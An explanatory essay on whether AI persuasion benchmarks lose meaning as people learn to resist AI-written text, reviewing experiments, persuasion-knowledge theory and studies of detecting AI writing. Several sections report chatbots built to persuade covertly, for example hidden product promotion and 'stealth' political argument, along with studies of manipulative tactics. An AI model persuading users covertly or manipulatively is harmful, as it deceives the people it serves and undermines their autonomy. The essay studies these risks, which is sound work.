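# Will AI persuasion benchmarks lose their meaning as people learn to resist AI-written text?

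## What do AI persuasion benchmarks measure, and how could they decay?

An AI persuasion benchmark is a repeatable test that scores a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how much its messages change people's attitudes or behaviour. The method comes from survey experiments in psychology and political science. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have used it on tens of thousands of people, and Google DeepMind published its own results when it released its model Gemini 3 Pro. Developers use these results to help decide whether a model needs extra safeguards.

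A persuasion benchmark score depends on how people respond to a model's messages, and those responses can change over time. Most AI benchmarks test tasks such as solving equations, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who reads it. People may grow used to chatbots and trust them more, or they may learn to recognise machine-written appeals and give them less weight. In either case, the same score would represent a different level of ability in 2029 than in 2026.

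### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the standard design at unusual scale, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a percentage scale. Software then randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. Each person in the treatment group exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

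Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 63, and the control group ends at 51. The effect is 12 percentage points rather than 13, because the control group shows that ratings would have risen by a point anyway. People may reconsider a question when they see it a second time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so apart from chance, only the conversation can explain the remaining gap.

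Persuasion benchmarks have no standard control group, and the choice of control changes the measured effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the results show what a chat adds to one-sided reading. The study also reports odds ratios (which compare the odds of a change of mind between groups) instead of percentage points, so readers can't directly compare its figures with those of the 2025 study.

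### Why the audience is part of the score

Four things at least go into the number, and it helps to write them down:

$$E(m, a, q, t) = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $E$ is the persuasive effect, $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average final attitude, $m$ is the model, $a$ the audience, $q$ the topic and $t$ the date. A league table of models reports $E$ as if it depended only on $m$. This is fair only if $a$, $q$ and $t$ are the same for every model.

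Measured persuasiveness depends on the exact version of the model and on the format. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that two releases of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were 3.5 points apart, although they were thought to be the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven earlier studies that used different models and formats, including single messages and dialogues, on subjects from health to politics.

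Results varied by topic in the DeepMind experiments, which involved 10,101 people and covered public policy, finance and health. In finance, chats with the model strengthened people's existing leanings more often than the cards did. In health, when the model had a goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, its chats strengthened those leanings less often than the cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran the experiments in three countries. Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States mostly resembled each other. These results call for some caution because the researchers pooled their experimental groups for this analysis and adapted the tasks to each country. Part of the gap may also reflect how readily people in each country revise an answer or sign a petition, regardless of who asks them. Even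 so, the differences are a reason not to treat a score from one population as a fact about the model.

A model's score can also change because the audience's initial opinions change, even if nobody learns to resist AI-written text. In the 2025 study, the average condition moved participants by 9.4 points overall, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. The same model would therefore score higher on a sample with more opponents, and its score could fall if public opinion shifted towards the position it argues for.

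People's beliefs about chatbots are also part of $a$. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that one reader may take a model's text as expertise while another takes it as scripted corporate messaging. Most experiments do not measure these beliefs beforehand, and averaging over all participants hides them. The date, $t$, is even harder to study, because an experiment that runs once covers only one value of $t$ and cannot show how the date affects the results.

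The formula also assumes that the conversation happens. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested how much that assumption matters in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

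Others have drawn similar lessons. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not carried over into the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. These doubts concern whether a benchmark score ever described persuasion outside the experiment. A benchmark could have that fault from the start without it changing over time. Decay is a separate question of whether next year's score will mean the same thing as this year's.

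### Three kinds of test

The experiments described so far use human participants and compare a model's messages with a control. A second kind of experiment also has human persuaders attempt the same task with similar participants. Their persuasive effect is the human baseline, and the main result is how far the model's effect is above or below it.

The third kind replaces the participants with language models that play the people to be persuaded. Such tests are cheap and fast. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives each simulated listener its own persona, because people differ in what sways them. However, the choice of simulator can determine the result. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares three simulated audiences and finds that the ranking of persuader models depends on which audience is used, and that trivial arguments sway two of the three.

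Some tests count manipulative tactics in the model's text without measuring how people respond to it, so changes in the public don't affect the results. But Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so counting them is no substitute for measuring people's responses.

### The 2026 study by the AI Security Institute and Oxford

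*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders so far. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 by researchers mostly from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people on the receiving end. Three of the experiments concerned attitudes to ten British policy proposals. Participants rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This active control accounts for any effect of simply spending a quarter of an hour with a chatbot.

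AI beat all of the human persuaders, including the skilled groups. The selected laypeople had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. Top performers in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
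|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

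To find out where the AI's lead came from, the researchers tried to close it. They first coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by one point, which is within the range of chance. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

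The handicap also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the handicap changed length, speed and content together. But when the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion.

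Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims should persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a long list might be likelier to include the one argument that suits a given person, or people might take quantity itself as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility matters most for the benchmark's future, because people could stop being impressed by quantity once they realise that a machine can produce it easily. If people are instead persuaded by the content, they would have to disbelieve the facts or the source to resist.

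The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, nor did they ask them to guess. Participants could therefore discount text for being AI-written only if they came to suspect it on their own. If the study were repeated later, the results would reflect whether people had become better at recognising AI or harsher towards it, but could not by themselves show which of the two had happened.

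The other feature is that many people took part more than once. In the three attitude experiments 4,055 participants account for 16,088 conversations, about four each. The statistical model makes some allowance for this:

$$\text{post} \sim \text{pre} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + \text{attempt} + (1 \mid \text{persuader}) + (1 \mid \text{persuadee})$$

In words, the model predicts a person's final attitude from their initial attitude, the policy issue, the group (AI, one of the human classes, or control) and the number of conversations they had already had ("attempt"). It also allows for differences between individual persuaders and between individual participants. The figures for "group" are the persuasive effects. "Attempt" lets ratings rise or fall with experience, but by the same amount in every group, so the model does not estimate whether the AI's effect shrinks as people get used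 to the exercise. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI's lead over humans was already present in participants' first session, so repetition can't have caused it.

### Fading, audience drift and a test that has become too easy

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated their proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 study had followed people for one month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

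The fall from 12.9 to 1.9 shows fading, the weakening of one person's attitude change in the weeks or months after a message. It doesn't show that people are becoming harder to persuade, because nobody in the follow-up held a new conversation. Audience drift is a change over time, in either direction, in how strongly the same message moves people. The formula separates the two once it includes the delay, $d$, between message and questionnaire. Fading is the fall in $E$ as $d$ grows. Drift is a change in $E$ as the date $t$ advances while $d$ stays the same, with new participants each time. Fading can occur without drift, since people whose opinions revert within a year may be just as easy to persuade the next time. Even if the public grows wary, a few people may stay convinced for good.

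To observe drift, someone would have to repeat the same task with the same model and comparable people at a later date. The two Hackenburg studies both tested GPT-4o, but they don't meet this condition because they used different sets of issues, different instructions to the model and different control conditions.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models have become too capable for it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score near the highest level observed and chance alone could explain the differences between them. The paper's saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. Nearly half of the 60 language-model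 benchmarks examined in the paper showed saturation.

Persuasion tests have a ceiling too. A participant who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10, and the 2025 study picked its first ten issues partly for their moderate public support, to leave room for movement. A lack of room may explain why AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 results was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement but 3.7 among those three quarters of the way up. As models get stronger, their scores would eventually bunch together near the top of such a test.

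Retesting an older model shows whether a benchmark is saturated or its audience has drifted. If the benchmark is saturated, the older model keeps its old score and its successors' scores bunch together above it. If the audience has drifted, the older model's own score changes. Suppose a model scores 12 points in 2026 and its successor scores 9 in 2028. The successor looks weaker. But if the 2026 model scores only 6 when retested on new participants in 2028, the successor is the stronger persuader and the audience has become harder to persuade. The benchmark has decayed in the sense used here, because the scores are still calculated correctly but 9 points no longer means what it did when the test began. The meaning of a safety threshold set in points would have changed too.

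Growing resistance could also make models harder to rank. If every effect halves, so do the differences between models, while the random noise in a sample of a given size stays about the same. The leading models would then become hard to tell apart at the bottom of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation", using a separate term because the scores have not hit a ceiling.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion might limit itself if people come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. They consider the evidence for this weak so far, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Their own data give another reason for doubt. Participants' sense that the chatbot had lied or made things up bore almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect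 match), and people who cannot tell when a chatbot is misleading them get little practice in resisting it. But people don't need to spot false claims to dismiss everything a chatbot writes, and Wardle and colleagues found people doing something close to this in the transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to argue people out of conspiracy theories. One participant told the chatbot that it could not distinguish nuance and took whatever it read as the truth.

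## How do people learn to resist persuasion?

The DebunkBot user who complained that the chatbot took whatever it read as the truth was using a theory of how the chatbot worked to dismiss its arguments. Consumer researchers call such theories persuasion knowledge, meaning what people believe about persuaders' motives and tactics and about how to cope with them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) set out the version of this idea that later work has built on. It argued that earlier studies of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about the goals and methods of those who try to influence them.

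### The persuasion knowledge model

In the model, a person facing an appeal draws on three kinds of knowledge: knowledge of the topic, of the persuader, and of persuasion itself. For example, someone whose boiler has broken may know a little about boilers, have heard that the salesman's firm does decent work, and recognize "this price is only good today" as a way of hurrying people. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the paper, adds that people rely more on knowledge of persuasion when they know little about the topic.

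The central mechanism is a "change of meaning". Once a person sees an action as a tactic, she interprets it differently and may respond differently. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant whose hygiene grade is missing from the review site Yelp. A reader who has never considered why a business might withhold information may assume the gap is a glitch, while a more experienced reader will suspect a bad grade. In the same way, people could come to see a chatbot's long list of facts as a trick rather than a sign of expertise.

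In the model, the new meaning doesn't have to be bad. Gurney and colleagues explain that persuasion knowledge helps people choose a response. People may be open to a seller who seems to be helping them towards their own goals, and sceptical of one who puts the sale first.

Friestad and Wright also held that knowledge of persuasion grows over a person's life and over the history of a culture. Age differences support the first claim. According to research that Nelson, Powell and colleagues review in *Using Subvertising to Build Families’ Persuasion Knowledge in Jamaica*, children aged 7 to 11 can usually pick out an advertisement and are beginning to understand that someone wants to sell them something. They start to suspect hidden motives at around 11, and adults go on learning from experience. Friestad and Wright left open whether the learning ever levels off.

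The historical claim matters more for benchmarks. As a tactic becomes widely known, people respond to it differently, so a finding about that tactic may hold only for the period when it was studied. Chen Xing describes consumers as "moving targets". This theory of audience drift gives a reason to expect the date of a persuasion experiment to affect its result. Age comparisons cannot confirm the theory, because testing ten-year-olds and forty-year-olds in the same month does not show how forty-year-olds in an earlier decade would have responded.

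Under the model, persuaders also adopt new tactics, which people then have to learn. A chatbot can switch from statistics to anecdotes from one message to the next, so there may be no single tactic for people to get used to.

### When people use what they know

People don't always use the persuasion knowledge they have. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use it when they suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. Whether they suspect this depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. Campbell and Kirmani compared people in the customer's position, who were busy with the conversation, with people who only watched the salesperson. Both groups took an obvious ulterior motive into account, but when the motive was less obvious, the customers tended to miss it and thought the salesperson more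 sincere than the observers did.

A person chatting with an AI is in a position like that of a customer talking to a salesperson. She has to read long messages, think and type replies, so she may be slower to suspect a motive than someone who reads the transcript afterwards. This is an inference from research on selling, and written chat gives her at least one advantage over the customer, because she can stop and reread.

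Conversation can also make people more suspicious. Gurney and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants judged a restaurant or a dog-walker with some information withheld. Some saw an ordinary listing, while others followed a conversation, which in one experiment was with the Google Assistant. Those who followed a conversation gave lower ratings and were more likely to remember that something was missing. People seem to wonder why a conversation partner has dodged a question but overlook a blank field in a table. A chatbot that evades questions might therefore lose more trust than a web page with gaps in it, but one that answers every question gives people no such cue.

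Most people don't notice when a chatbot is actively trying to sell them something, even if they know it is a chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted particular products. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot actively tried to persuade them, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide its intent. About four in five of those who noticed bias in the first case could also name the promoted product, or roughly 18% of that whole group. An explicit sponsorship label raised that share to 35.1%. Participants largely kept their choices after the researchers revealed the persuasion.

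Most evidence pooled from multiple studies comes from advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) combined 57 data sets from 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content. The labels helped people identify the content as advertising, increased their persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered their opinions of the brand and the source. This is broadly the sequence the model predicts.

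Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, pooled evidence on how marketers' actions, rather than labels or the audience's age, affect what people know about persuasion. They found a nonlinear relationship, so the same change in marketers' behaviour can add a lot to this knowledge at one point and little at another. Resistance to AI-written text may therefore not grow in proportion to the amount of it.

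The sequence can also stop early. Nelson and colleagues cite studies in which children under 12 were fairly good at recognising advertising, but games built around a brand still persuaded them. Seeing the game as an advertisement seems necessary for scepticism but not sufficient. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* describes a study of 8- and 9-year-olds in which only the children who saw such a game as a type of advertising were more sceptical of it. The usual explanation for this scepticism is reactance, in which people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to think for themselves restore it by questioning the claims.

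### Forewarning and inoculation

People can also get help from a forewarning that someone is about to try to persuade them. It reveals the persuader's motive, which Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers failed to infer.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosure weakens persuasion by a chatbot that argued on behalf of a campaign. Participants shifted by about 13 points on average, whether they received no disclosure or learned only that they were talking to an AI. Those who learned that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them shifted by 6.3 points, an estimated reduction of 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). This last group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 on a seven-point scale. They did not leave early, so the warning must have changed how they dealt with the arguments. In a real campaign,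 some of them might have ignored the chatbot altogether, which the experiment could not measure.

A vaguer warning can help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) covers two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom read a general warning about AI persuasion before a political conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time anyway, so the raw change in attitude is a poor measure of persuasion, but comparing the warned and unwarned groups is still informative.

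Inoculation lets people practise resisting persuasion. The social psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A person first learns that one of her views is likely to be attacked. She then meets a weakened opposing argument and reads a rebuttal or writes her own. When she later meets the full-strength argument, she has a reply ready and some experience of using it. Later versions teach people about a misleading technique, such as the use of fake experts, in the hope that the protection will carry over to other subjects. Years of contact with clumsy chatbots could in principle work as an unplanned inoculation, but they could also teach people to look for faults that newer models no longer have.

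Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned 62 pairs of mothers and adolescents in Jamaica either to a control group or to attend two workshops, where families learned about advertisers' tactics and made parodies of food advertisements. One family changed the KFC slogan "so good" to "no good". Both mothers and adolescents became more confident in their knowledge of persuasion, and the mothers' gain was still present 10 to 11 weeks later. The trial measured confidence and critical thinking, but not whether food advertisements had become less effective on these families, which is the effect that matters for a persuasion benchmark.

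Nelson and colleagues also review earlier school programmes, where some gains lasted longer than others. American children aged 8 and 9 who had taken a course on alcohol advertising understood its persuasive intent better straight afterwards, but not three months later. Their improved judgement of how realistic the advertisements were did last. In South Korea, an hour-long lesson raised knowledge of advertising in both third and fifth graders. Only the fifth graders kept that knowledge, but both groups kept their scepticism, so people may stay suspicious after they forget the reasons for it.

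Warning people that a claim is false can later make them more likely to believe it. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly told older adults that a claim was false. The repetition helped them remember immediately afterwards that it was false. But repetition also makes a claim familiar, and people tend to believe a familiar claim when they don't remember where they came across it.

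### Fair tactics and the cost of suspicion

Better knowledge of persuasion can also make a message more effective. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge led people to trust a persuader more when the tactic was credible, and to view the persuader and the offer more favourably. For instance, a buyer who thinks about why a seller would offer a money-back guarantee may conclude that the product is sound. Isaac and Grayson consider this consistent with the 1994 model, since people who understand tactics can recognise good ones as well as bad ones.

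The most persuasive conversations in the 2026 experiments by the AI Security Institute and Oxford were full of factual claims, and many readers would consider reasons and evidence a fair way to persuade. They could recognise that a machine wrote the text, understand its purpose, and still find it convincing, which seriously complicates the expectation that the public will grow resistant to AI.

People may have learned to resist familiar sales tactics. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that people preferred AI-written advertisements to human ones by 18.2 percentage points overall, and by 26 points when the advertisements appealed to authority. When they appealed to scarcity ("Limited Time Only"), AI had no advantage. The paper attributes this to persuasion knowledge, meaning that consumers know the tactic and resist it, whoever wrote the advertisement. That is plausible, but the result doesn't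 establish it. The AI and human advertisements could be equally popular because both work, and there may be little room for skill in telling people to hurry.

It would be good if people learned to prefer fair tactics. General suspicion is less desirable because it also makes people doubt true messages. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review, describes how people may generalise from one bad experience to a rule such as "all advertising is untruthful". Someone who applied the same rule to chatbots would be safer from fraud but would also ignore sound medical advice.

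Experiments that use only false or manipulative messages miss this cost. Suppose that a training course cuts the share of people who believe a false message from 50% to 30%. It looks like a success until a second test reveals that belief in a true message has fallen from 80% to 60%. The gap between the two is 30 percentage points both before and after the course, so people have become harder to convince without getting any better at telling true from false. (These figures are invented.)

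Some evidence suggests that training can be more selective. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about AI by playing a language model in training, then met AI persuaders in several scenarios. They cited the AI more often than untrained participants did, both as a reason for accepting ethical appeals, such as a donation request, and as a reason for refusing in an unethical scenario called MakeMePay. This pattern is only descriptive, and across the scenarios people mostly gave reasons unrelated to AI, such as caring about children or keeping within a budget.

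Political loyalty may keep people from mistrusting AI sources that deserve it. A reader commenting on an article about AI persuasion in Tom Stafford's newsletter doubted that people would learn to mistrust bad AI sources, because those who fear the other side tend to forgive a source that seems to be on theirs. If that is right, people will discount AI-written text mainly when they already disagree with it. Persuasion tests would measure much of that resistance, since they often have the model argue against the participant, but they would not measure how readily the same people accept a chatbot that agrees with them.

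### How much force would AI text lose?

For AI-written text to lose force because it is AI-written, three things have to happen. The reader must recognise that a machine wrote it, see it as a tactic, and discount it, meaning that she gives it less weight as a result. A simple formula combines these steps:

$$\text{new effect} = \text{old effect} \times (1 - \text{share who recognise} \times \text{discount})$$

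The discount is the average loss of persuasive effect among the people who recognise the text, so it covers the second and third steps together. A discount of one half could mean that all of them give the text half its former weight, or that half of them dismiss it completely while the others see nothing wrong with it.

Here is an invented example. A message used to move people by 10 points. Now 30% of readers recognise it as AI-written, and the discount is one half. Out of every 100 readers, 70 still move by 10 points and 30 move by 5. The average is (700 + 150) / 100, or 8.5 points, and the formula gives the same answer:

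$$10 \times (1 - 0.3 \times 0.5) = 8.5$$

The effect stays at 10 if nobody recognises the text, however much people say they would distrust a machine, or if everybody recognises it and nobody minds. If only 30% recognise it, the effect cannot fall below 7, even if they all ignore the message.

Estimating the two factors requires separate kinds of experiment, one on how well readers identify AI-written text and one on how they respond once they know AI wrote it. In experiments on readers' responses, trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the persuasive effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosing AI involvement often changes how people evaluate content more readily than what they select or share.

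The same calculation works for noticing an intention to persuade. In the experiment on disclosing the chatbot's purpose, persuasion fell by 6.83 points from about 13, so noticing the intention reduced it by roughly 52%, if everyone took in the disclosure. Without a disclosure, people have to notice the intention for themselves, as 22.3% did in the study of commercial chatbots. If noticing had the same effect on them, persuasion would fall by about 12% overall. This is only a rough illustration, because the studies involved different people and tasks, but it suggests that a warning can reduce persuasion far more than unaided vigilance. Software might also help people notice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) both present tools for exposing manipulative tactics in conversations with AI. Such tools could weaken AI persuasion in daily life without changing benchmark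 scores, if test participants don't have them.

The formula assumes that people who recognise AI text would otherwise have changed their views as much as everyone else. But they might be heavy chatbot users who find chatbots unusually convincing, or stubborn people whom no message would have persuaded much. The formula also assumes that recognising AI text only affects how much weight people give the message, and doesn't make anyone stop reading.

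Another assumption is that the old effect contained no discounting, but some participants in the 2026 experiments may already have suspected that they were talking to a machine. Comparing two dates therefore requires dividing the later value of the bracket by the earlier one. In the invented example, a later rise in recognition from 30% to 60% would lower the effect from 8.5 points to 7, a fall of about 18%. Putting 60% straight into the formula would suggest a fall of 30%.

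The discount is negative if recognising a fair tactic raises trust, as in Isaac and Grayson's studies, and the effect then rises above 10. The discount is greater than one if people resent the attempt so much that they move the other way. It may also shrink over time, because someone who remembers an argument but forgets why she distrusted it may come to find it more persuasive. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

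Finally, the formula leaves out readers who mistake human writing for a machine's. They would discount the human writing too, so the human baseline would fall along with the AI's score. If the AI's effect is 10 points, the human baseline is 8, and general suspicion takes 15% off both, the scores become 8.5 and 6.8. The AI's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, but the AI is still 1.25 times as persuasive as the humans.

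## Can readers recognise AI-written text, and will they still be able to?

Readers have to notice that a message is AI-written before they can discount it for that reason. Most people researchers have tested do little better than chance, but a few who regularly write with chatbots are right more than nine times in ten.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested 4,600 people shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants read self-descriptions from job, dating and Airbnb profiles, some written by real users and some by GPT-3-era language models. In the three main experiments, they identified the source 50% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Neither paying participants for correct answers (51.6%) nor telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%) helped much.

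People relied on consistent clues, but these were often misleading. They tended to attribute grammatical mistakes and long words to AI, though both were more common in the human profiles. They also took talk of family as a sign of a human writer, though it didn't indicate either source. Repetition and nonsense were better clues. When a separate group judged profiles only on these, a simple rule based on their answers identified the source 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues also showed that a persuader could exploit the misleading clues. They selected AI profiles with the features people think of as human, and readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

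### Who can tell?

Four years later, the general public seems no better at recognising AI-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts by 1,054 people, who rated human and AI writing so similarly that chance could explain the difference. They found text from small, freely available models as hard to recognise as text from GPT-4o. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that readers identified the origin of 58.6% of fake AI-written content but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written content. If that holds for political arguments, an accurate case for a policy would be harder to recognise as AI-written than a dishonest one.

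Professional expertise in a subject doesn't seem to help readers much in recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from their colleagues' advice. In another, university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

People who often write with AI may be better at recognising its text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each from its headline. Nine people then judged all 60 articles. The four who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The five who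 often used the models for writing or editing caught 92.7% without any training, and wrongly flagged only 4% of the human articles. The weaker group was nearly as confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale against 4.4.

These results show that skilled readers exist, but not how common they are. After one person did extremely well, Russell and colleagues looked for four more with a similar background, and all four did well too. Their skill may well come from frequently writing with AI, although editors and copywriters may also be unusually careful readers.

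### What a good score is worth outside the test

Half the articles in that experiment were AI-written. Outside a test the share may be much lower or higher, and this changes how far anyone can rely on a reader's verdict. If $b$ is the share of texts that are AI-written, $h$ the share of those that a reader catches and $f$ the share of human texts that she wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged text really is AI-written is

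$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

*Beyond Detection* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote over 5% of recent Wikipedia articles. Suppose one of the skilled readers checks 1,000 texts, of which 50 are AI-written. She catches about 46 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 human ones, so only 55% of the texts she flags are AI-written. Her overall accuracy is about 96%, compared with 95% for someone who labels every text as human-written.

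When AI writes nearly everything, a reader who calls a text AI-written is almost always right, but most of the texts she accepts as human-written are also by AI.

| AI-written share of texts | Skilled reader: flagged texts that are AI-written | Skilled reader: accepted texts that are human | Other readers: flagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | over 99% | 5% |
| 50% | 96% | 93% | 52% |
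| 95% | over 99% | 41% | 95% |

The last column hardly differs from the first, so an ordinary reader's suspicion is almost no evidence that AI wrote a text. Such suspicion can still do harm. In 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI and later cleared of misconduct (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*).

False alarms also affect persuasion benchmarks that have a human baseline. In the earlier example, an AI moves people by 10 points and humans move them by 8. If readers give half weight to anything they suspect is AI-written, the unskilled readers' error rates reduce these effects to about 7.2 points for the AI and 5.9 for humans, so the AI keeps most of its lead. The skilled readers' error rates reduce them to about 5.4 and 7.8, which puts the humans ahead. The half weight is invented, but the comparison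 shows that general suspicion and real skill would have very different effects on the same benchmark.

### Do people suspect AI when nobody asks?

People taking a recognition test are told to look for AI, whereas a persuasion experiment may never mention it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied how people judge the senders of personal messages. According to an account from the University of Michigan, participants who were told nothing about the authorship formed impressions as positive as those of participants who were told that a human had written the message. They seem to have assumed that the author was human. Yet 46% of the 647 participants had used AI to write a message in the previous two weeks, according to Lee (2026) in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies. Developments Today's *A revealing contradiction in how people judge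 AI-generated communication* reports that even people who used it every other day were not notably more suspicious.

A small reminder can change this. Lee also describes experiments from October 2026, mostly with Chinese students. Some participants first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation, and they became more suspicious even of later messages that contained no sign of AI. News coverage could make a whole population more suspicious within weeks, without making anyone better at recognising AI.

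Some readers suspect AI authorship without being prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books from early 2026. Only 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book, but this rose to 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for bland writing. Repeating the count each year would show whether suspicion is spreading, but not whether it is correct.

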